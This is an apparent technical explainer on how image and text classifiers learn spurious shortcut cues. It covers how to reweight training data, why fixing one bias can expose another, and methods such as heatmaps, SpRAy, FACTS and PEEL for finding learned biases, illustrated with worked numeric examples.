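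Co-occurrence counts are more useful for choosing which cues to test than for deciding which ones a model has learned. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested how many correlated features affect a model's predictions. In MultiNLI, for example, the odds that a sentence pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when it contains "never". They used statistics like this to select ten features of the text, then edited sentences to remove a feature without changing the correct label and measured how the model's prediction changed.

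The language model BERT relied on nine of the ten features, and the related model RoBERTa relied on six. Both had trained on the same sentence pairs, so the counts could not have predicted the difference. On data for classifying reviews as positive or negative, the models relied on none of the correlated features, and correcting for those features did not help.

A shortlist can also leave out biases that matter, so a low bar for inclusion makes sense, such as the 20% cut-off Singh and colleagues used on COCO-Stuff. For a model that starts from an existing network, the list should also include cues that are common in the earlier training data, if available, and cues known to be easy to learn, such as colour.

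If a developer has reason to think that a model uses a cue, they can use the cue's co-occurrence counts to choose initial weights. Suppose 90% of the samples are bias-aligned and there are two equally common labels. A weight of 9 on the bias-conflicting samples would balance the data, with an effective sample size of 36%. If a threshold like the one in the tool-use experiment applied, lowering the bias-aligned share to 70% would be enough. That takes a weight of only 3.9 and leaves an effective sample size of 69%. The developer can't determine the threshold from the counts, so they would have to try several weights and measure the bias of each resulting model.

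## Why the right weights depend on the bias the model has learned

Co-occurrence counts can show that an image is unusual, but not whether it should get more weight. An image may conflict with one bias cue and agree with another, so the same weight can correct one model and make another worse. Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate this in their textbook with a data set in which cats, dogs and people often appear together, and the task is to say whether an image contains a cat. According to the textbook, giving a large weight to an image of a cat with a dog but no person helps only if the model relies on people to recognise cats, and makes the problem worse if the model relies on dogs.

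### Cats, dogs and people

The table shows an imaginary training set of 1,000 images.

| | Dog and person | Person only | Dog only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 300 | 150 | 30 | 20 |
| No cat | 60 | 90 | 70 | 280 |

Both people and dogs are correlated with cats. Of the 600 images with a person, 450 show a cat, so the probability of a cat is 0.75. Of the 400 images without a person, 50 show a cat, so the probability is 0.13. The probability of a cat is 0.72 with a dog and 0.31 without one.

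In 30 images, a cat appears with a dog and no person. The rule "a person means a cat" gets these images wrong, while the rule "a dog means a cat" gets them right. With a ten-fold weight, they count as 300 images. The probability of a cat when there is no person then rises from 0.13 to 320/670, or 0.48, so the absence of a person is much weaker evidence against a cat. But the probability of a cat when there is a dog also rises, from 330/460 (0.72) to 600/730 (0.82).

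Some of that increase comes from giving cats more weight overall. The *odds ratio* is the odds of a cat with the cue divided by the odds without it, so it does not depend on the total weight of cats. It falls from 21 to 3.3 for people and rises from 5.5 to 10 for dogs. Weighting these images therefore helps a model that relies on people and harms one that relies on dogs.

The next table compares several choices of weights. Each cell gives the probability of a cat with the cue, then without it.

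| Images with extra weight | Person | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 / 0.13 | 0.72 / 0.31 |
| Cat and dog, no person, ten-fold | 0.75 / 0.48 | 0.82 / 0.31 |
| Cat and person, no dog, three-fold | 0.83 / 0.13 | 0.72 / 0.56 |
| Cat alone, ten-fold | 0.75 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.49 |
| All groups, balanced on people | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.34 |

If a model relies on dogs, the samples to up-weight are cats with a person but no dog, and this strengthens the correlation with people. Cats on their own conflict with both cues, so up-weighting them weakens both correlations, but there are only 20 of them.

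In the last row, all four combinations of "cat or no cat" and "person or no person" have equal total weight. This removes the correlation between cats and people without strengthening the one between cats and dogs. The damage in the second row came from up-weighting, among the cat images without a person, only those with a dog. A developer who up-weights individual images because they look unusual can easily do this by accident.

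A model may also rely on a combination of cues, such as a dog and a person appearing together. Suppose the probability of a cat is 0.83 when both are present and 0.31 otherwise. The ten-fold weight on cats that appear with a dog but no person raises the second probability to 0.52. This helps the model, although the same weight would harm one that relied on dogs alone.

### Train first, then choose the weights

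Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that a developer can determine the weights in such cases only by the following routine:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Use an unbiased test set to find out which cues, or combinations of cues, it is biased towards.
3. Give more weight to the samples whose combinations of cues are unlikely under those biases.

Sample weights chosen after training a model can address the errors it actually makes. Singh and colleagues' bias score is one way to find out which biases a model has learned. It measures how far a trained classifier's confidence drops when the usual context is absent.

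Breaking one correlation may not be enough. The textbook describes a data set in which fish always appear in the hands of fishermen. Adding images of fish in water breaks that correlation, but the model may then learn that water means fish. The developer would have to test the model again, add images without the new bias, and repeat until any remaining shortcut is harder to learn than the task. Even then, the model may still be biased, because the developer can test only the cues they think of.

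### An additive rule for several cues

Alavi analyses what happens when training removes some biases but not others. In this simplified model there are two labels, one task cue and several bias cues, and each cue points either to the correct label or to the wrong one. The classifier is linear, so the cues' contributions add up. For a group of samples whose task cue is correct, the margin is

$$M=s_{\text{task}}+\sum_{j\ \text{aligned}}s_j-\sum_{j\ \text{conflicting}}s_j$$

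Here s is the strength of a cue. The classifier gets the group right if M is above zero. For logistic regression with unlimited data, s is ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of training samples in which the cue points to the correct label. The maximum-margin classifier also gets the group right if M is above zero, but its s is the square of the feature's size.

Alavi removes a bias by editing the training images so that the cue takes a random value, for example by giving every bird a random background. The cue's strength then becomes zero, so the cue drops out of the sum.

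Suppose the task cue has a strength of 1, the people cue 1.5 and the dog cue 2. In logistic regression, cues with these strengths point to the correct label in 73%, 82% and 88% of the training samples. The table gives the margins of the four groups.

| Conflicting cues | No edits | People randomised | Dogs randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Person | 1.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
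| Dog | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Person and dog | −2.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Before any edits, the model classifies the dog-conflicting samples correctly because the task cue and people together outweigh the dogs. When the developer removes the people bias, the task cue alone is too weak, and the margin falls from 0.5 to −1. The people bias had been compensating for the dog bias, which remained. In general, removing an aligned cue of strength s turns a group from right to wrong exactly when its margin was above zero but no larger than s.

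The worst case still improves, with the lowest margin rising from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that removing a bias never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model. Worst-group accuracy stays at zero in the example because a margin of −1 is still an error, so it doesn't reflect this improvement. Accuracy averaged equally over the four groups falls from 75% to 50%, and a developer who watched only this average would conclude that the edits had done harm.

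The rule also implies that not every bias must be removed. The model gets every group right once the task cue is stronger than all the remaining bias cues combined, and the quickest way to reach that point is to remove the strongest bias cues first. Alavi gives an example with a task cue of strength 1.39 and bias cues of 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. If only the strongest bias cue is removed, the model fails on samples that conflict with the second strongest, even though it got those samples right before. Removing the two strongest fixes every group, even with the weakest still present.

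### From edited images to weights

Alavi's theorem is about edited images, but weighting can have the same effect under three conditions:

- The cues are independent of one another within each label. Otherwise, weights based on people also change how often dogs appear.
- The training set contains samples that conflict with the cue. An edit can create such samples, but a weight cannot.
- The final classifier still responds to weights, which the maximum-margin classifier does not.

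Under these conditions, multiplying the weight of every sample that conflicts with a cue by w changes the odds that the cue is right from ρ/(1 − ρ) to ρ/((1 − ρ)w). The cue's strength in logistic regression therefore becomes

$$s' = s-\ln w$$

In the example, a weight of 4.5 on person-conflicting samples reduces the strength of the person cue from 1.5 to zero and causes the same new errors as the edits. Even a weight of 1.7 is too much if the dog cue stays as it is, because ln 1.7 is 0.53, which exceeds the dog-conflicting group's margin of 0.5.

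Weights on both cues avoid this. Suppose samples that conflict with the people cue get a weight of 3, those that conflict with the dog cue get 4.5, and those that conflict with both get the product, 13.5. The cues then have strengths of 0.4 and 0.5, which together are weaker than the task cue, so the model classifies every group correctly. Removing both correlations completely would take weights of 4.5 and 7.4, or 33 for samples that conflict with both cues. The smaller weights leave an effective sample size of 46% of the data, compared with 25% for the larger ones.

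This calculation takes the strengths from the training data, but a deep network may not learn the biases at those strengths. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four added cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time, so going by the counts, all four should have been equally strong. But changing the patch or the border moved the network's score about twice as far, on average, as changing the tint or the stripes. In one of five training runs, the network barely used the stripes, so the same weights would not have suited all five networks.

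### The Whac-A-Mole finding

The UrbanCars dataset has two biases, the background and a second object. Li and colleagues showed that training a model against one can increase its reliance on the other. They named this after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

Each bias was measured as a gap in percentage points. The background gap is the accuracy on images where only the background is unusual, minus the accuracy on a test weighted like the training set. The object gap is the same difference for images where only the second object is unusual. The table shows the results when the training method had bias labels for one cue, both or neither.

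| Bias labels in training | Method | Background gap | Object gap | Gap with both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Background | Discarding to equal groups | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object | Group DRO | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Object | Discarding to equal groups | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both | Group DRO | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
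| Both | Discarding to equal groups | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

With labels for one cue, both methods reduced that bias and made the other bias two to four times as large. The two cues are independent within each type of car, so the object still matches the label in 95% of images when the backgrounds are balanced. The object gap therefore widened without a stronger correlation in the data. This fits Alavi's explanation that a familiar background had helped the network with images that had an unusual object. The network did better on images with both cues unusual in every case, as the rule also predicts for the worst group.

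Training with labels for both cues kept both gaps smaller than ordinary training did, but it lowered accuracy on the test weighted like the training set. Only about ten of the 4,000 training images in each class have both an unusual background and an unusual object. Cutting all eight groups to that size leaves about 80 of the 8,000 images, and accuracy on that test fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. With group DRO, it was 91.6%.

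The right weights can change during a single training run. After one epoch of ordinary training, the network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the second object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Li and colleagues tested Just Train Twice (JTT), which up-weights the samples that a briefly trained model gets wrong. With weights from the one-epoch model, the background gap shrank to −8.1 and the object gap grew to −13.3. With weights from the two-epoch model, the background gap grew to −23.3 and the object gap shrank to −5.3.

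### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found an unplanned bias in ImageNet. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters with the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. To test for the bias, they made ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark to every validation image. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

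The team then retrained the last layer of such a network on images with altered textures. The accuracy drop on a test with unfamiliar textures shrank from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but the watermark now raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. Altering the backgrounds had a similar side effect. This is weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results, because ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class and the six extra points correspond to three of them. In both cases, the fall in accuracy over the whole watermarked set hardly changed.

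Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit. Another classifier predicts which kind of change a test image shows, and the layers' predictions are combined accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the background gap to −2.1 and the object gap to −2.7. The method requires knowing which cues to edit, but it doesn't need bias labels.

### Removing one bias at a time

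Alavi tested the additive rule by training networks with every combination of biases removed. For the pictures of cats and dogs with four added cues, there were 16 combinations, each with five training runs. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of zero. Removing all four biases raised it to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

Removing one more bias significantly changed a group's accuracy in 72.5% of the 512 comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. When the removed cue had been helping and another cue still conflicted with the label, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

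One prediction failed. Removing an aligned cue should make no difference to a group once all its conflicting cues have been removed, but these groups lost 8.5 points on average. Most of the loss came from removing the last bias. Some cats and dogs are hard to recognise in such small pictures, and the added cues had been helping the model classify them correctly.

Alavi also added four more cues and removed only the original four biases. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% on groups where only the remaining cues conflicted with the label, so removing some biases did not make the networks ignore the others.

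A version of Waterbirds with two biases shows the effect in photographs. The biases are the background and a watermark reading "© PHOTOSTOCK", which goes with one type of bird 90% of the time. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy after training with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both.

| Conflicting cues | Ordinary training | Background randomised | Watermark randomised | Both randomised |
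|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Background | 91.9% | 99.5% | 86.2% | 98.6% |
| Watermark | 97.3% | 93.5% | 99.5% | 98.4% |
| Background and watermark | 66.5% | 93.5% | 85.8% | 98.3% |

Randomising the background lowered performance on images with a conflicting watermark by 3.8 points, and randomising the watermark lowered performance on images with a conflicting background by 5.7 points. Performance on the worst group improved at every step. A version of CLIP's image network showed the same pattern.

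The losses are much smaller than in the example with dogs and people because the bird itself is the strongest cue here. With the average strengths Alavi measured, the rule predicts no errors in any group. The errors come from individual birds that are hard to recognise, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

In simulations of the linear model, the effect was also much weaker when only half the training images had been edited. Only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, compared with 98% when every image had been edited, because the covered cues kept part of their strength and still compensated for the others. Based on the formula s − ln w, moderate weights would probably likewise reduce one bias less but expose fewer of the others.

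### Weighting methods with two biases

The Waterbirds experiment also included JTT, so it tests weighting as well as edits. JTT raised accuracy from 91.9% to 97.0% on images with a conflicting background, but lowered it from 97.3% to 86.9% on images with a conflicting watermark. On images where both conflicted, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 83.1%.

JTT had a similar effect in Alavi's rebuilt version of UrbanCars. The background gap shrank from −8.3 to −1.2, while the object gap widened from −10.1 to −16.4. The UrbanCars result is less certain than the watermark result because it comes from three training runs rather than five, and the object gap had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, compared with one point for the watermark result.

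The two papers also differ on which bias is larger after ordinary training. Li and colleagues found a larger gap for the background, while Alavi found a larger gap for the second object. Both used the same type of network and the same 95% correlations, but different training settings. A developer who relied on one paper's ordering could start with the wrong bias in a model trained with the other paper's settings.

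Alavi compared worst-group accuracy across several data sets. JTT, Group DRO and DFR (which retrains the last layer on balanced data) all used bias labels at some stage. "Exact edits" replaced backgrounds, watermarks or objects using the original parts of each image. An image generator produced the "generated edits" after an automated search for the model's biases.

| Method | Waterbirds with watermark | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
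|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| JTT | 83.1% | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| Group DRO | 85.6% | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| DFR | 89.6% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Exact edits | 98.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | Not possible |
| Generated edits | 78.9% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

Exact edits did best wherever they were possible, which was only on images that researchers had assembled from separate parts. Generated edits did worse than Group DRO and DFR on all four data sets. The generator often failed to change the bias cue, and on CelebA the method did no better than ordinary training. Alavi did not tune any method separately for each data set, which may have put some at a disadvantage. For example, JTT's 80.6% on Waterbirds is below the 86.7% its developers published.

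Edits can also damage the task cue. Alavi simulated this by pasting in a bird of the other type while keeping the old label. With only the backgrounds randomised, swapping the bird in 5% of the training images lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. With both the background and watermark biases removed, it fell only from 98.2% to 96.8%. When only the backgrounds are random, the watermark in an image with a swapped bird usually still matches the old label, so the network can fit that label by relying more on the watermark.

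## Finding out which biases a trained model has learned

To choose sample weights for a model, a developer has to know which cues the model relies on. If the developer already has a list of candidates, for instance from co-occurrence counts, they can test each one. Unlisted biases take more work to find, because someone first has to notice what the model's errors have in common.

### Tests for cues on a list

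The simplest test compares the model's predictions with the labels of every cue, on a test set where the cues are uncorrelated. The nine equal cells of colours and shapes form such a set. Suppose each cell has 100 pictures, and the model gets all 300 pictures on the diagonal right. In the other 600, its answer matches the shape 180 times, the colour 390 times and neither 30 times. Its predictions then match the shape labels in 480 of the 900 pictures (53%) and the colour labels in 690 (77%). If the model ignored a cue, its predictions would match that cue's labels about 33% of the time. The shape score alone would only show that the model is poor at recognising shape, but the colour score shows that this is because it often follows colour instead.

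This test needs labels for every cue, but only on the test images. If no labelled cue accounts for the predictions, as with the face networks of Scimeca and colleagues, the model is probably using an unlabelled one.

A developer can also change only the task cue in an image. If the model still gives the original answers, it was not relying on that cue. Alavi did this with the watermarked version of Waterbirds by pasting in a bird of the other type. The network gave the new bird's label for only 58.8% of the images after ordinary training, compared with 97.0% after training with random backgrounds and watermarks. On the pictures of cats and dogs with four added cues, the ordinarily trained network never gave the new animal's label.

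The opposite test changes a bias cue and keeps the task cue, so a fall in accuracy shows that the model relied on the bias cue. In Alavi's experiments, swapping the background changed 13.1% of an ordinary network's predictions on Waterbirds and 22.9% on UrbanCars. Swapping the second object in UrbanCars changed 18.0%. After training on randomised cues, the figures were 1.5%, 1.0% and 0.3%, respectively.

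Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, applied this test to everyday scenes by removing selected objects from photographs and measuring how the models' outputs changed. They found that a model for outlining the parts of a street scene relied heavily on cars to recognise the sidewalk.

| Test | What it needs | Sign of a learned bias | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
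| Compare predictions with every cue's labels | A labelled test set with uncorrelated cues | Agreement with a bias cue well above chance | Unlabelled cues |
| Change the task cue | A way to remove or replace the object | The original answers survive | Which other cue the model uses |
| Change a bias cue | A way to edit the cue but not the object | Accuracy falls | Cues that nobody edits |

An edit can change a model's prediction even if the model doesn't rely on the cue that was removed. For example, erasing a person may leave a smudge that affects the prediction. The developer should therefore compare the edit with a similar one that leaves the cue in place. The bias score for COCO avoids edits, but it compares different photographs, which may also differ in difficulty.

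### When the test set has its own correlations

A test set can suggest a bias that the model does not have. Suppose a model that identifies cooks in photographs ignores gender but responds to kitchens. It labels 50% of people in kitchens as cooks, and 10% of people elsewhere. In the test set, 60% of the women and 20% of the men are in a kitchen, so the model labels 34% of the women and 18% of the men as cooks. This 16-point gap looks like gender bias, but it would disappear if men and women appeared in kitchens equally often.

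*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) examines this problem in four widely used sets of real photographs with gender labels, including one from COCO. The researchers changed features of the photographs other than gender and measured the models' bias again. Small changes, such as masking 10% of the objects or slightly blurring the background, shifted the bias scores by up to 43% for versions of CLIP and up to 175% for models that generate text about images.

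These are the largest shifts rather than typical ones, and a percentage change can look large when the original score is close to zero. But they show that a bias score may partly measure the model's response to objects and backgrounds. A test set of real photographs without any such correlations is very hard to build, so *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* recommends publishing each bias score with a measure of how much it changes when other features change.

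### Heatmaps

When nobody has a list of cues, a common starting point is a *heatmap*, which colours each part of an image according to how much it contributed to the prediction. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the network's output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the neurons of each earlier layer:

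$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here R is a neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, and z_ij is how much neuron i contributes to neuron j in the next layer. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1, they receive 4.5 and 1.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the output score.

Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiles in images of faces with a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. The heatmaps clearly highlighted the watermark, and in some images it completely outweighed the mouth.

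A heatmap shows where the evidence is in an image but not what it is. A watermark in a corner is easy to identify because it occupies its own part of the image, but a bright patch over someone's hair could reflect the hair's colour, length or style. Cues that cover the whole image, such as a colour tint and a background texture, are hard to tell apart because they overlap in the heatmap.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a bias to someone who doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they planted cues in training data and checked that the models relied on them. Heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective at revealing the unknown cues, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also point to a cue the model was not using.

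A *counterfactual explanation* shows what would have to change in an image to change the model's prediction, rather than which regions influenced it. A generator alters the image as little as possible until the prediction changes, and a person compares the two versions. If the face starts to smile, the network has probably learned the task cue. If the watermark darkens and the mouth stays the same, the network has probably learned the bias. The generator has to produce a realistic picture, because tiny changes that look like random noise can also flip a prediction without showing which cue the network uses.

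### Sorting heatmaps into groups

One heatmap can look fine even if the model is badly biased, since the bias cue may be missing from that image. *Spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy) therefore looks for patterns across a whole data set:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image, either for the pixels or for a later layer of the network.
2. Connect each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between more similar ones.
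3. Use the eigenvectors of this network of links to describe each image with a few numbers.
4. Sort the images into clusters, and have a person decide whether each cluster shows a sensible way of making the prediction.

For example, in a set of digits where half the zeros were red, one cluster contained zeros that the model recognised by colour and the other contained zeros that it recognised by shape. The clusters reveal the bias and also supply the bias labels that up-weighting, Group DRO and DFR need.

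Delzer and Bender tested how well this works when bias-conflicting images are very rare. They used five data sets, each with two classes and one bias cue. Camelyon17 has microscope images of tissue with and without cancer, and its bias cue is the colour tint, which depends on the hospital that made the image. Follicles shows ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. Its task cue is the number of cell layers, and its bias cue is the follicle's size. The other three are an artificial set of small squares on a background and two sets of faces from CelebA.

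For every data set except Follicles, they made two versions with 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the bias cue matched the label in 98% of the images in each class, so each class had a rare group of ten images. In the asymmetric version, the cue matched the label in half the images of one class, and only the other class had a rare group of ten. Each rare group was split into eight training images and two validation images. The next table compares the rare groups with the clusters that Delzer and Bender identified. Where there are two rare groups, each cell gives results for both.

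| Data set | Bias cue | Rare images | Images in the cluster | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 10, 10 | 10, 11 | 100%, 82% |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 10 | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | Watermark opacity | 10, 10 | 30, 12 | 20%, 58% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | Watermark opacity | 10 | No usable cluster | – |
| Blond hair, both versions | Gender | 10, 10 and 10 | No usable cluster | – |
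| Camelyon17, symmetric | Colour tint | 10, 10 | None, 11 | –, 73% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Colour tint | 10 | 11 | 82% |
| Follicles | Follicle size | 125, 114 | 92, 145 | 76%, 63% |

The clusters were consistently accurate only for the squares. In one class of the smiling set, the cluster contained six of the ten rare images and 24 others, so if a developer had up-weighted it, most of the up-weighted images would have been the wrong ones.

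Some of the failures may have revealed unexpected biases. In Camelyon17, the images clustered by a black bar that covered part of a few pictures, all of them in one class. In the blond-hair set, they clustered by background colour. Both features may have become correlated with the label by chance when Delzer and Bender drew their small samples, but they could not check this because the features had no labels.

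Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the images and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. They also had to try different network layers, and the best layer varied between data sets. Clear heatmaps did not guarantee good clusters. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the bias cue could have reproduced their results.

### Corrections based on the clusters

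Delzer and Bender then compared five ways to correct the networks, using true bias labels first and labels from the clusters second. Besides Group DRO and DFR, they tested three methods based on explanations:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the bias cue and removes it from every image's features.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to that direction.
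- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters images until the network's prediction changes. A teacher, normally a human expert, checks whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the altered image joins the training set with its old label.

Their main measure was average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. The table averages it over the five data-set versions for which they had results with both kinds of labels.

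| Method | True bias labels | Labels from clusters |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD, which uses no bias labels | 85.0% | 85.0% |

With labels from the clusters, DFR kept only about a third of its improvement. CFKD did best overall, and had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions when the other methods had true labels. But on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, its average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

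The design favoured CFKD. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD could use information that the other methods lacked. Bender is also one of the method's developers. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images, usually just 32. The network already classified nearly all of these correctly, which left almost no error to learn from.

The results are also noisy, since a validation accuracy based on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On the symmetric squares, the cluster labels were almost identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with the cluster labels and 79.6% with the true ones. A gap of seven points between two methods on one data set is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The low scores of DFR and Group DRO don't contradict their good results on Waterbirds and CelebA, where many more bias-conflicting images were available.

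### Grouping a model's errors

Another way to find unlisted biases is to look for groups of images that the model gets wrong. The difficulty is that a large network can memorise its rare training images, so the errors that would reveal the bias disappear. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, first make the bias stronger and then cluster the images:

1. Train several networks with L2 penalties of different strengths, drawing each class equally often. A strong penalty makes it hard to memorise exceptions, so the network relies more on the easiest cue.
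2. For each network, measure how much the probability of the correct label varies within each class. Keep the network with the largest average variance.
3. For each class, cluster held-out images by the biased network's output and by their CLIP features, which record what the image shows.
4. Rank the clusters by accuracy, and show a person the most typical images from the worst ones.

The first step uses the harm that a strong penalty did to the rare groups in ordinary training on Waterbirds. The second step works without bias labels. Suppose a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for the 95% of aeroplanes in the sky and 0.05 for the 5% on the ground. The variance of these probabilities is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.9², or about 0.04. If the network gave every aeroplane a probability of 0.9, the variance would be zero.

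For the clustering, FACTS fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions. The weight of cluster j for an image with CLIP features z and biased output b is proportional to

$$p_j\,P(z\mid j)\,P(b\mid j)^{\alpha}$$

where p_j is the cluster's share of the class. A larger α gives the biased output more influence, which helps to separate bias-aligned images from bias-conflicting ones. The CLIP features help to keep different conflicting groups apart, such as aeroplanes on land and aeroplanes on water.

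Yenamandra and colleagues tested FACTS on Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++, a set of real photographs of objects in different settings. They built versions of NICO++ with six classes, each usually appearing in one of six settings, so there were 30 bias-conflicting groups to find. They measured the share of the ten most typical images in a cluster that belonged to a bias-conflicting group. FACTS improved on earlier methods by up to 35 percentage points.

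The method assumes that the bias cue is easier to learn than the label. If the task cue were the easiest to learn, a strong penalty would amplify it instead of the bias cue. The method also assumes that each image has at most one bias cue, which is not true of UrbanCars. Finally, the result is a set of photographs rather than the name of a cue, and a person can easily see a pattern in ten photographs that has nothing to do with the errors.

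In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues checked such guesses with new images. They started with 11,225 questions about photographs that GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, had answered wrongly. GPT-4o suggested a misleading cue for 1,717 of them, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these suggestions. In one kind of error, the model called the weather rainy because someone was holding an umbrella, even though the sun was visibly shining.

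For each remaining question, the team generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower when the cue was present. Only 124 of the 194 questions met this threshold, so an explanation that passes review by both a model and a human can still be wrong.

Even this test is fairly loose, because 30 points is a difference of only three pictures. A model that got half the pictures right regardless of the cue would show such a difference by chance about 13% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would do so about a third of the time. The 124 confirmed cues therefore probably include some with no real effect.

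### Testing edits suggested by mistakes

Alavi's procedure is called PEEL, for "propose, edit, evaluate, learn". It connects the search for unlisted cues with the tests that alter an image. In the version that takes its suggestions from the model's mistakes, the steps are:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. For each class, collect up to 200 held-out images that the network gets wrong or only just gets right, and the 500 training images that it classifies correctly with the most confidence.
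3. Use other AI models to describe both sets and propose differences in context, such as "a seaside setting".
4. Edit images to add or remove each proposed feature, and measure how much the network's score changes compared with placebo edits.
5. Audit 50 of the edits that an automatic check has accepted. Discard the type of edit if it may damage the task cue more than 15% of the time.
6. Retrain the network with the remaining cues randomised, and go back to step 2. Stop when no edit has a larger effect than the placebos.

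A model's mistakes help reveal its biases because many of the misclassified images are bias-conflicting. On Waterbirds, 93% of the difficult landbirds were on water, compared with none of the confidently classified ones. There were fewer mistakes in the version with watermarks, where only about six images in each difficult set were misclassified. In one run, the procedure found the watermark only in the second round, after addressing the background.

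The choice of placebo mattered. Alavi first compared each edit with a slight change in brightness and a slight blur. But the procedure selected the confident images for their unusually high scores, so almost any large edit is likely to lower those scores. Harmless edits, such as replacing one forest with another, passed the test in 10 of 30 cases, even though they should not count as evidence of bias.

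Alavi then added edits of this kind to the placebos. Of 64 harmless edits in a second set, 14 had passed the old test, but none passed the new one. All 34 real edits from the first round still passed. The new placebo also eliminated false alarms about cues that retraining had already dealt with, which had occurred in 9 of 28 tests. Alavi made this change after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

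The audit is necessary because a large change in score doesn't show that a cue is a bias. Swapping the bird also changes the score, as it should. All 50 audited bird swaps changed the correct label, so the procedure discarded them. None of the 50 background or watermark edits did, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 5.8%. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with watermarks was 85.6% instead of 98.2%. Alavi automated the audits, using the known parts of each image or a second AI model, and did not test how well people would perform them.

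The suggestions included the background and watermark on the altered Waterbirds set, both bias cues on UrbanCars, and gender on CelebA. But the tests with exact edits were easier than real discovery. They allowed only edits that the benchmark's construction made possible, such as swapping backgrounds, and a language model matched each suggestion to one of these edits or to none. The measurement step rejected none of the 89 suggestions it could test in the first round, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the procedure would reject a plausible but wrong suggestion about a new data set.

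### Why counting changed predictions can fail

PEEL measures the change in the network's score because counting changed predictions can miss biases that support each other. Suppose the task cue contributes 1.0 to the score for the correct label and two bias cues contribute 0.8 each, for a total of 2.6. Reversing one bias cue lowers the score by twice its contribution, or 1.6, which leaves 1.0, and the prediction stays correct. Reversing both lowers the score to −0.6 and makes the prediction wrong. A developer who reversed one cue at a time and counted errors would miss both biases.

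Alavi tested this on pictures of cats and dogs with eight added cues, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. Randomising any one cue changed at most 1.3% of the predictions. A version of the procedure that counted changed predictions found no bias in three of five training runs, one cue in another, and all eight in the last. The version that measured scores found all eight in every run, and worst-group accuracy rose from zero to 71.2%.

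The same weakness affects the test of whether accuracy falls after a bias cue changes. If accuracy holds, the model may ignore the cue, or it may use other cues that give the same answer. A developer can tell which by looking at the scores or by changing several cues at once.

### Exact and generated edits

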